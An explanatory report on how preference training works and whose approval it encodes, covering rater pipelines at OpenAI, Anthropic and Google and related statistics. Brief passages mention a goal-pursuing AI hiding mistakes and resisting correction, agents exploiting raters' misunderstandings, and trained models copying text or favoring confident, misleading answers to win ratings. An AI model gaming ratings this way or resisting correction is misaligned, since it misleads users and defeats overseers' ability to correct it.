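# Hired raters and intended principals: whose approval preference training learns

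## How a rater's choice becomes a model's behavior

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. At that stage the model can continue almost any passage, but it often fails to follow instructions, and it reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in the writing. Companies therefore train the model further before they release it as an assistant. In one part of this training, called preference training, people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers of that kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* as currently the dominant one.

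Most of the people who make these comparisons are paid contractors. Research papers call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers; "rater" here covers them all. They work from a guideline, a set of written instructions on what makes one answer better than another. Most of the people who later use the assistant are not among these raters.

### From a prompt to a tuned assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the process OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a set of models made from GPT-3 and released shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in). OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, and the resulting model was the starting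 point for the later stages of training.

Raters next compared the model's answers. Customers had typed most of the prompts into a test page for earlier versions of the model, and the raters had written the rest. The model produced several answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked between four and nine of them. Ranking collects many pairwise choices at once, since four ranked answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Raters had to infer what the prompt's writer had wanted, and to skip the prompt if they could not tell.

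A second network, the reward model, takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on rankings for about 33,000 prompts to give the higher number to the answer a rater had preferred. To test how well reward models predict raters' choices, they also split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward model's scores therefore roughly reflect the preferences of one pool of raters, and they predict fairly well the choices of other people whom the same company hired in the same way.

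In the last stage, the starting model answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the starting model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. The raters' judgment affects this stage only through the reward model's scores, which are given to answers that no rater has ranked.

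A model trained hard enough on such a score will produce answers that the reward model rates highly and a person would not. To limit this, the developer subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from the starting model. Developers usually call the weight on that penalty beta.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), an increasingly popular alternative, trains the assistant directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, as Coyne notes.

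### What a 70% majority turns into

The link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Write rA and rB for the scores of two answers, A and B. The probability that a rater picks A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Inverting the formula gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds, rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gap. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose an arbitrary zero point, and they used the average score of the raters' own written answers.

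In an invented example, a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Answer A is confident, "Yes, an occasional dose is fine." Answer B is hedged, "Often yes, but it depends on the tablets and on your kidneys, so check with a pharmacist." In this example, 70% of raters prefer A.

During training, the loss for each choice is −ln(P), where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater picked. If raters choose A seventy times and B thirty times, the total loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A is 0.7. The learned gap between the two answers' scores is therefore ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In practice, a single pair rarely gets a hundred votes. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, so a reward model learns raters' 70% preference for confident answers over hedged ones from comparisons across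 many prompts.

The final stage then maximizes the expected score minus beta times the distance from the starting model. (InstructGPT's full objective has another term, which protects general language skills and does not matter here.) With only two possible answers the best solution has a short form:

tuned odds of A = starting odds of A × exp((rA − rB) / beta)

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, its odds of giving A over B are 1. With beta at 0.1, the exponent is 0.85 / 0.1, or about 8.5, so the tuned model favors A by about 4,800 to 1. Users will almost never see the hedged answer, even though three in ten raters preferred it.

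If users make the choices instead and 60% of them prefer B, the gap becomes ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in B's favor, and the tuned model gives B about 58 times as often as A. The prompt, the two answers, the formula and the penalty are the same as before.

| Beta | Trained on raters (70% for A) | Trained on users (60% for B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A by 2.3 to 1 | B by 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | A by 5.4 to 1 | B by 2.3 to 1 |
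| 0.2 | A by 69 to 1 | B by 7.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | A by about 4,800 to 1 | B by about 58 to 1 |

At a beta of 1, the tuned model reproduces the split among the raters. Below 1, it exaggerates the split, and the smaller the beta, the closer it comes to giving the majority's answer every time. These results hold at the exact optimum. A real training run stops short of that optimum, uses noisy scores and involves far more than two possible answers, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, and a ratio of 4,800 shouldn't be expected in a deployed product.

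How much it matters who chooses depends on whether most raters and most users prefer the same answer. If 70% of raters and 55% of users prefer A, training on either group makes the model favor A, though training on the users would make it give A only about 7 times as often as B. If the same 15-point gap instead puts the two majorities on opposite sides, switching from one group to the other reverses the model's usual answer.

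### Five candidates for the judge

People other than raters and users also have some claim to settle the ibuprofen question. The rater's claim is the simplest, because the rater makes the choice in the current pipeline. But the rater sees only a line of text and a few answers, and doesn't know which tablets or which patient the question is about. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater, with only the prompt to read, may have misunderstood what the user meant.

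A researcher or policy employee at the developer usually writes the guideline that raters follow, and that person's influence can reach the trained model's behavior. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome because it depended on factors such as the cannonball's size and density and what the pumpkin was made of. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have favored answers that hedge, and the reward model would have learned to favor them too. The researchers did not test this explanation, but the training process allows for each step. In the ibuprofen case, such a guideline would move raters toward B, whatever they would have chosen without it.

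The user who wrote the prompt knows things that nobody else in the chain knows, such as the name on the packet, and faces the consequences of the answer. But the user asked because they did not know the answer, and they may well like a wrong one that sounds confident.

A pharmacist could say which answer is correct, but pools of general contractors contain few pharmacists, and OpenAI's instructions generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Skipping is sensible, but a skipped item adds no comparison to the data. When a similar question comes up later, the reward model still produces a score by extrapolating from the comparisons that raters felt able to make.

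The model's advice can also affect people who never use it, such as the relatives who look after the patient, the clinic that treats the complication, and anyone the user passes it on to. Ouyang and colleagues counted the wider population among those with a stake in how the model behaves, and doubted that any single model could match everyone's preferences. They claimed only that their own model followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers.

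### Principals

Developers define whom a model should serve without starting from raters. Anthropic sets out its intentions for its Claude models in *Claude’s Constitution*, which uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude), and users. Anthropic wants Claude to trust them in roughly that order, though not strictly, since users have some entitlements that an operator cannot remove. Claude should also consider the interests of people who are not its principals, but it does not act on their behalf. If it negotiates for one person against another, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's side. The text dates from January 2026, when it replaced an older approach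 that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, described as training the model to follow a simple list.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets up a similar arrangement by ranking instructions. Fixed rules from OpenAI come first, then rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, then instructions from "developers", then those from users, and last a set of defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI's "developers" are customers who build on its models, whom Anthropic calls operators; elsewhere in this report, "developer" means the company that trains the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restates OpenAI's ranking and adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one that it wants its models to pursue on their own initiative. The summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change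 to the ranking.

A principal is a party the model is meant to serve or answer to: the developer, the business customer or the user. Neither company includes the public or raters among those who instruct the model, though some people would count the public as a principal.

Raters work for the developer and follow its guideline, so one could argue that their choices convey the developer's approval indirectly. That holds to the extent that raters choose as the developer would have, which can be measured. The argument also assumes that the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment. Coyne distinguishes that role from two others, in which raters supply independent evidence or hold some authority of their own.

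### Actual approval and idealized judgment

Each of these parties might also judge differently with more time or knowledge. A user who likes answer A on first reading might prefer B after an hour with a pharmacology textbook. Actual approval is what people give with the time and knowledge they have. Idealized judgment is what they would approve of with full information and enough time to think. A developer can collect actual approval but can only estimate idealized judgment.

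Approval as a target for AI systems goes back to a 2014 proposal by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked on InstructGPT. He wanted an alternative to machines that pursue goals, because a capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. Christiano imagined a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such agents approval-directed. Mistakes should do limited damage under this design. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and Hugh notices, but Arthur has no reason to work against him. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to Hugh, so at chess he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win.

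The words "at length" already suggest idealized judgment, and a follow-up on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, goes further. Its agent maximizes the extent to which its operator would consider an action good "upon reflection", a phrase that *Abstract approval-direction* concedes still needs a formal definition. Christiano was wary of unlimited reflection, because a person who thinks for long enough may end up with different values. It seemed safer to him to use what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk. He also sketched a version without this hypothetical, in which Hugh rates some actions and Arthur learns from those ratings to predict the rating of any other action. Actual approval then becomes a training target, much as it does with a reward model, which learns from a limited number of real judgments to predict the rest.

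Christiano saw difficulties that carry over to preference training. An agent that maximizes Hugh's ratings may find actions that Hugh rates highly because he has misunderstood them. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having approval guide the agent's internal reasoning as well as its outward actions, which the pipeline described above does not attempt. The form of the rating can also cause problems. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur drives on, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. The rating doesn't reflect how bad a collapse would be. A choice between two answers also leaves out how bad the worse one is, so seventy raters who mildly prefer a brisk answer outweigh thirty who think it dangerous.

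In Christiano's proposal, one person, Hugh, owns the agent, gives the ratings and lives with the results, so it doesn't matter in which role he approves. Preference training differs most from the proposal in splitting these roles among different people. A contractor gives the ratings, an employee of the developer writes the guideline, and users and the people around them live with the results. It is therefore unclear whose approval is meant when someone says that a model learns from its overseers' approval.

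## What developers' documents and raters' own accounts say about the job

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper on training an assistant from human choices. Both papers describe in some detail how the company found its raters, what it asked them to look for and how it checked their work. OpenAI picked a small team whose judgments resembled those of its researchers and stayed in close contact with them. Anthropic looked for people who wrote well and mostly let them decide what made an answer helpful.

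### OpenAI's forty contractors

OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT with a screening test. Candidates marked which prompts and answers in a set were sensitive, meaning toxic, sexual, violent, political or otherwise likely to upset someone. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt. Researchers had judged the same material and counted how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates then wrote answers to prompts that called for tact, and researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. Ouyang and colleagues asked about this because they wanted a team that could spot offensive speech for many groups, and they could not legally hire people by demographic criteria.

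The cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6 out of 7, though the researchers applied them loosely and chose the final raters by their own judgment. Someone who regularly ranked answers differently from the researchers would probably not have got the job, so any later agreement between raters and researchers partly reflects the hiring. The screening may have mattered little for coarse judgments. OpenAI hired a second group through the same vendors without the test, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did.

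Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could talk to the raters. Raters received introductory training and brought difficult cases to a shared chat room, where researchers answered them. During the project, the researchers also rewrote the guideline when it was confusing or when they had a clearer idea of what they wanted to measure. For a time, raters marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped that question because raters could only speculate about how a customer would use the text.

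The largest change was to the raters' priorities. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues described the second order as "what we really care about". They did not use it in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They would then have had to decide how much risk was acceptable in each application and how to stop the model from refusing innocent questions, which they left to later work.

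The guideline for the final evaluation made an exception for answers that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. Raters could prefer these unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. The ibuprofen question is medical, so a rater in the final evaluation should have put accuracy and safety first. A rater producing training data had more reason to reward the plain "yes" the user hoped for. The reward model learned only from the training data, so it learned from raters who followed a different order of priorities from the one the researchers used to judge the result.

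This makes it hard to treat a rater's preference as something fixed that training picks up. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on rating being a paid job, and on who was paying.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

That remark comes from section 5.2 of the paper, "Who are we aligning to?", which describes how several groups shaped the training data. Besides the raters, OpenAI's researchers put their preferences into the data through the guideline and their rulings in the chat room. Customers' prompts determined which kinds of request the model learned to handle.

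Customers are often businesses whose users may want something different. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want. Raters could not account for such conflicts because they did not see where a prompt came from or where the answer would appear.

The paper also discusses people who had no part in the data. OpenAI's customers were not typical of everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward people those employees knew.

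Customers chose the subjects of the prompts they typed, but none of them ranked answers for the training data, so their approval was not part of that data. Raters had to guess what customers would approve of, and they marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of the test prompts. That figure excludes prompts that raters misread without noticing.

As one remedy, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. Another was to train models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, so that each group could use its own version. They pointed out that a model adapted to one group could still affect everyone else, and that someone would have to decide whose preferences to use.

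### Anthropic's paid conversations

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described a setup in which the rater also played the user. The rater opened a conversation with the model and asked for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn the model gave two answers, and the rater chose one and continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

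This removes one source of error in OpenAI's process, since a rater who wrote the question knows what it meant. But the rater still differs from an ordinary user. Someone who asks about ibuprofen for a paid task may not have a headache or take blood pressure tablets, and loses nothing if the answer is wrong.

Anthropic ran a second task in which raters tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and then picked the more harmful of two answers. The first batch of data contained 42,000 comparisons of this kind and 44,000 for helpfulness. So in nearly half of that batch, raters picked the worse answer, and Anthropic had to reverse those choices to learn what people would approve of.

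Most of the raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Anthropic invited workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification, then looked at the most active ones, roughly 20 of whom had produced about 80% of the data. It read their conversations, judging mainly how sophisticated and varied these were, and kept a list of the workers it wanted to continue with. It later hired people through Upwork, with similarly light checks.

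Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They did not filter raters by agreement with the researchers, and they later found that agreement was poor compared with OpenAI's. They had hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. This is harder to expect if about 20 people supply most of the judgments, because the usual argument for crowds is that many independent errors cancel out. However, the figure of 20 describes an early stage, and the pool changed over the course of the project.

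Anthropic did not define helpfulness for its raters. It told them that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward answers that were both helpful and honest, but it did not expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues called such links probably one of the simplest possible "lies" to debunk.

The reward models made a similar mistake. Anthropic's researchers had written pairs of answers to test whether the models preferred the honest one. In three cases, a model confidently preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the model rated an account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors well above a reply that apologized for not knowing. People had written these test answers, whereas the training data contained only answers from models,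 and Bai and colleagues thought this difference might explain the errors. They did not test whether raters who seldom check facts could also have taught the models to reward answers that look well informed.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the reward model's scores matched how often raters chose each answer, and found a close match for helpfulness. They concluded that users will prefer the assistant's answers at a predictable rate if the raters represent those users well, but the paper does not examine whether the raters do.

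### Ten minutes on one comparison

OpenAI had already tried a slower kind of rating in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. A comparison took raters about 10 minutes on average. The raters were 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI paid them by the hour, gave them a video and a detailed instruction document, and put them through a paid trial of a few hours.

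A rater following the full procedure read the question and the first answer, judged how trustworthy its sources were, and marked how well they supported each claim. The rater then did the same for the second answer, scored the pair on several qualities and gave a final verdict. For most of the project, raters had to follow the full procedure on only one item in ten and could go straight to the verdict on the rest. Only the verdict entered the training data. Nakano and colleagues also merged "much better" with "better", so the data did not distinguish a rater who had found a serious fault in one answer from a rater with a mild preference.

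Nakano and colleagues asked raters whether each claim was "supported", meaning that it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it. Raters did not have to find out whether the claim was true, because the researchers thought independent research would be too difficult and too subjective. Raters can judge support from the material on the screen, so the method works with people who are not experts in the subject. However, a false claim with a respectable source counts as supported.

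The project also showed how a careful guideline can lead raters to judge answers differently than users would. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple, original explanations. OpenAI's guideline put the absence of unsupported claims first and answering the main question second, and it did not reward simplicity or originality. When comparing WebGPT with the most popular answers on Reddit, the researchers worried that these criteria might not match those of real users, so they hired new raters who had never seen the detailed instructions and gave them much shorter ones. Those raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answer 69% of the time.

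Nakano and colleagues nevertheless put more trust in a different test, in which raters with the full guideline compared WebGPT's answers with those of people using the same browser. They did so partly because detailed instructions made the comparisons more consistent and easier to interpret. Developers who want clean data will usually make the same choice. As a result, the raters whose choices are easiest to interpret have also been trained not to judge as ordinary readers would.

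OpenAI surveyed the raters on InstructGPT and WebGPT. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who replied, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and none disagreed, and all 19 were glad to have done the work. Six found it repetitive. WebGPT's raters gave similar answers in 41 responses over three rounds. These are the most favorable accounts of the job, and OpenAI collected them from people it was paying. Only about half of the InstructGPT team replied, and the WebGPT survey went only to raters who had completed at least 32 tasks, which left out anyone who gave up early.

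### Google's raters

Journalists have described much more hurried work on Google's assistant, first called Bard and later Gemini. Other companies supply most of the workers, and the accounts come from people who worked for those companies.

Bloomberg interviewed workers at two of these companies, Appen and Accenture, in 2023 and obtained some of Google's instructions. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarized the findings. Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer, and some earned $14 an hour. Google asked them to judge certain answers from what they already knew or from a quick web search, and told them that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. One example in the training material was an answer about the correct dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Contractors had to decide whether the advice was helpful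 and accurate. This is close to the invented ibuprofen case, but a mistake about a dose could do more direct harm.

In the same year, Google began to assemble a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees, including writers and teachers (Goreja, 2025). Many of them worked for GlobalLogic, a software company owned by Hitachi. Fraizer (2025) found that GlobalLogic paid general raters from $16 an hour and super raters $20 or more for the same kind of work. Those hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues after the agency took its share.

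Workloads varied widely. In June 2024 the Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* drew on about half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers and on written testimony signed by others. In that testimony one worker, with the support of seven colleagues, described completing close to a thousand tasks a day. That leaves about 29 seconds per task in an eight-hour day, in which a WebGPT rater at ten minutes per comparison would have finished 48. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the testimony does not define a task and some tasks may have needed only a glance, but nobody could read two long answers and check their claims in half a minute.

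In September 2025, Futurism relayed the Guardian's interviews with Google's raters, whose complaints included tight deadlines and guidelines that kept changing. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that the workers had no idea how their output was being used or for what purpose. Ouyang and colleagues also changed their guidelines during their project, but their raters could ask the people who wrote them what a change meant.

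GlobalLogic's raters had less opportunity to ask questions. Fraizer reported that by May 2025 the company had forbidden content moderators to ask one another too many questions, while expecting them to maintain 97% accuracy. OpenAI, by comparison, had accepted candidates who agreed with its researchers about three times in four. A 97% target gives a worker a strong reason to predict the official answer rather than report an honest disagreement, although moderation may have clearer right answers than comparing two helpful responses does.

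Disagreements at GlobalLogic went to managers. Allison Harbin, who holds a doctorate and worked on Gemini for six months, told the Christian Science Monitor that the people with the final say on the model's ethics were not ethicists. The same people settled disputes over how the model should answer questions such as why a rapidly aging population in Asia is a bad thing. If her account is right, managers' approval decided contested questions, rather than the rater's or, directly, the user's.

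### The end of skipping

InstructGPT's raters generally skipped items beyond their expertise, though some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they could not read. Google's guideline for Gemini once told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics.

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported from internal guidance that the rule on skipping prompts had changed, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gave the details. GlobalLogic's raters could no longer skip a prompt on the grounds that it needed specialized knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that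 skipping had been meant to pass the item to someone better qualified.

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy because raters would only rate what they understood. She added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used in aggregate to measure how well Google's systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which reported her reply, found it broadly plausible but doubted that it would reassure everyone.

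Google's reply matters to the question of whose approval a model learns. If Google uses these ratings only to measure its systems, a rater who misjudges a dose of lisinopril does not teach Gemini anything directly. The mistake could still affect Gemini indirectly, because a company that measures its models by such ratings will tend to keep the versions that score well. The reply also covers only ratings, and GlobalLogic's staff did other work. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, told Fraizer that he often rewrote the model's answers or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

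Google's point about style is less reassuring than it may have intended. A rater with no medical knowledge can see that an answer is clear, polite and well organized, but a wrong answer can have those qualities as easily as a right one. If Google counts such a rating toward the overall quality of a medical answer, it rewards presentation where accuracy matters most. Google could use the notes about missing expertise to set these ratings aside, but it did not explain in its statement what it does with them.

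### How far to trust the workers' accounts

The workers who talk to journalists are few and are not a random sample, so their accounts can't show what a typical rater experiences. The Christian Science Monitor spoke to about half a dozen people, several of whom had left or gone unpaid for weeks. Fraizer's main sources were organizing a union, and GlobalLogic had fired two of them. People in a dispute with an employer have reason to describe the job at its worst. Workers also face pressure not to talk. GlobalLogic told them to keep their work on Gemini secret, and the contractors who spoke to Bloomberg did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

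Some of the claims have better support than others. The change to the skipping rule and the advice against rigorous fact checks both come from internal documents that journalists saw, and Google defended the new wording when it responded to the report on skipping. Many workers reported the pay rates. The figure of a thousand tasks a day comes only from signed testimony, and Harbin is the only source for who settled disputes.

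It is also complicated to say whose instructions these raters were carrying out. Google told Fraizer that they "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet", Google's parent company, and that Hitachi was responsible for their working conditions. Yet Google reportedly instructed GlobalLogic to stop raters from skipping. A rater hired through an agency was therefore three contracts away from the company whose product they were judging, while still applying that company's criteria. Their choices could reflect what Google approved of only to the extent that Google's intentions reached them accurately, and they had no chat room with Google's researchers where they could check.

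### Credentials and current disclosure

Companies have since put more emphasis on qualifications. GlobalLogic's super raters needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off more than 500 people, about a third of its data annotation team, and presented the cut as a move toward specialist trainers. However, more than 200 workers at Google's contractors lost their jobs at about the same time, most of them at GlobalLogic and many of them super raters. Some suspected they had been preparing their own replacement, because Google was reportedly developing a model to rate answers.

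A degree improves a rating only if it matches the question. Many of the academics GlobalLogic recruited came from the humanities, and a doctorate in English doesn't help a rater judge an answer about the dose of a blood pressure drug. One of them, Hayes Hightower Cooper, worked on answers about cricket statistics and about growing black mold in petri dishes. Raters who can skip unfamiliar subjects will mostly judge what they know, so their qualifications are relevant to their ratings. If they have to rate everything, the average level of education in the pool is weak evidence of how well anyone judged a particular answer.

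OpenAI and Anthropic described the raters behind research models from 2021 and 2022. Those descriptions may not hold for the assistants the companies sell in 2026, but they show what a developer can publish. The papers gave the number of raters or the share of data that a few of them produced, the platforms the raters came from, how the company selected them, and either the main criteria or long extracts from the guideline.

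Outsiders have had to assemble comparable facts about Gemini from leaks and interviews. Fraizer put GlobalLogic's workforce at about 1,400 raters in May 2025, down from 1,800 in January. The total number of people who do this work for Google is not public. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimated that it could be as high as 12,000, across seven to ten contractors.

These accounts leave out several facts that bear on whose judgment Gemini reflects. They do not show which ratings, if any, train a reward model and which only measure the finished product, or whether a few prolific raters supply most of the data, as happened at Anthropic and on WebGPT. They also do not show how often raters judge subjects they have noted as outside their field. Only fragments of the guideline are public, so an outsider who notices that Gemini hedges its medical answers cannot tell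 whether raters like hedging or Google told them to reward it.

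## Where raters, developers and experts judged the same answers

The most direct way to test whether raters choose as developers or experts would is to have raters judge the same answers as those developers or experts. Researchers usually report the result as an agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges pick the same answer. With two options and no ties, judges who pick at random agree half the time on average.

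If raters and researchers agree on 63% of comparisons, we can't tell whether the two groups want different things from an answer without also knowing how often members of the same group agree with each other. Two researchers might also agree only 63% of the time, because many pairs of answers are almost equally good and people misread things and get tired.

### Separating noise from a difference between groups

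Take a single comparison, and let p be the share of group X that would choose answer A and q the share of group Y that would. Two members of X who choose independently agree if both pick A or both pick B, which has a probability of p² + (1 − p)². For two members of Y the probability is q² + (1 − q)², and for one member of each group it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the first two and subtracting twice the third leaves 2(p − q)². If aXX, aYY and aXY stand for the three agreement rates over a whole set of comparisons, then

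average of (p − q)² = (aXX + aYY − 2aXY) / 2

In the ibuprofen example, 70% of raters and 40% of users preferred the confident answer. Two raters would therefore agree 58% of the time, two users 52%, and a rater and a user 46%. The formula gives 0.09, which is the square of the 30-point difference.

In another invented example, two raters agree 73% of the time, as do two researchers, but a rater and a researcher agree 63% of the time. The average squared difference is 0.10, and its square root is about 0.32, so the share choosing a given answer typically differs by about 32 percentage points between the groups.

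That average could arise if the groups differed by 32 points on every comparison. It could also arise if each group was unanimous but opposed to the other on one comparison in ten, and their preferences were identical on the other nine. In the second case, a reward model trained on the raters would learn the opposite of what the researchers wanted on a tenth of the material, which would matter a great deal if that tenth consisted of medical questions.

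If the two groups do not differ, the rate of agreement between them equals the average of the rates within each group. It can be higher only because of sampling error or because the three rates come from different material.

The formula assumes two options, judges who choose independently, and three rates measured on the same comparisons. If judges can also declare a tie, the result no longer describes a single gap, because the groups can differ in how often they call ties as well as in which answer they prefer. Independence fails if judges discuss an item before they choose. Having many judges also helps, because when a handful of people make most of the choices, as at Anthropic and on WebGPT, their personal habits are hard to tell apart from the preferences of raters in general.

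### Raters who rewarded copying

In an early OpenAI project, raters rewarded something the researchers had not wanted. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters working through Scale AI read each text and chose the best of several summaries. Under their guideline, they were to favor summaries that were useful, accurate and understandable on their own, and to penalize any information that was not in the text.

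After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. By majority vote of three, raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, taking the first three sentences of the text, which beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and by 60% to 40% on news.

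Copying helps accuracy, since a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 texts of each kind and found 26 and 29 of the copied summaries accurate. A version of the model that had also learned from human summaries paraphrased more, and only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. Raters were told to penalize inaccuracy but were not told to penalize copying.

This does not explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that what the raters had judged did not match the quality they had wanted the model to learn. They suggested that some raters had mainly checked for copying, because copying is easy to spot and checking for it is quick. They inferred this from the results and did not test it on the raters.

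Scale AI's quality checks were poorly suited to finding such a problem. The company first had a few trusted raters judge a set of items, kept the items on which several agreed, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as hidden tests. These tests could catch careless freelancers, but not a habit that the trusted raters shared.

### Closing the gap by training raters

A follow-up at OpenAI tried to prevent a second mismatch. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used their own judgment as the standard for a good summary, and hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. In the terms Coyne later used, these raters were meant to extend the designers' judgment. New raters practiced on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and for some of these comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers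 had chosen and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, held office hours, and dismissed those who performed worst.

The team then measured agreement on several sets of comparisons. The margins are one standard error.

| Who judged | What they compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rater and a researcher | Summaries from one early model | 77% ± 2 |
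| Two researchers | Summaries from one early model | 73% ± 4 |
| A rater and a researcher | The training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Two raters | The training data | 72% |
| A rater and a researcher | The final evaluation | 73% ± 3 |
| Two raters | The final evaluation | 73% ± 2 |

The formula gives a difference of zero when applied to the final evaluation with the researchers' 73%, which comes from the early model's summaries. For the early model's summaries alone, it gives a slightly negative number if two raters would have agreed about 72% of the time. A real difference can't be negative, so this reflects sampling error and the mixing of different material.

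Either way, the raters seem to have chosen much as the researchers did, but the estimate is imprecise. If the errors in the three rates are independent, an average squared difference of about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical gap of 19 points, is only one standard error from zero. Agreement rates that look almost identical can therefore be consistent with a difference nearly two-thirds as large as the one in the ibuprofen example.

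Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Using that figure in the formula as the researchers' rate, with 72% for two raters and 73% between the groups, would produce an apparent gap of 32 points. But the 95% is not comparable with agreement between people who worked alone. Some of the rise may come from one colleague deferring to another, and some from both noticing something they had missed, which would bring them closer to an idealized judgment. The rate alone cannot show which happened.

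Stiennon and colleagues also had three raters judge some of the training comparisons and took the majority choice, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting removes individual mistakes, but it amplifies a preference that most raters share. If 60% of raters favor the answer that researchers reject, a majority of three will favor it about 65% of the time. Because voting brought the raters closer to the researchers overall, much of the disagreement between the two groups was probably noise.

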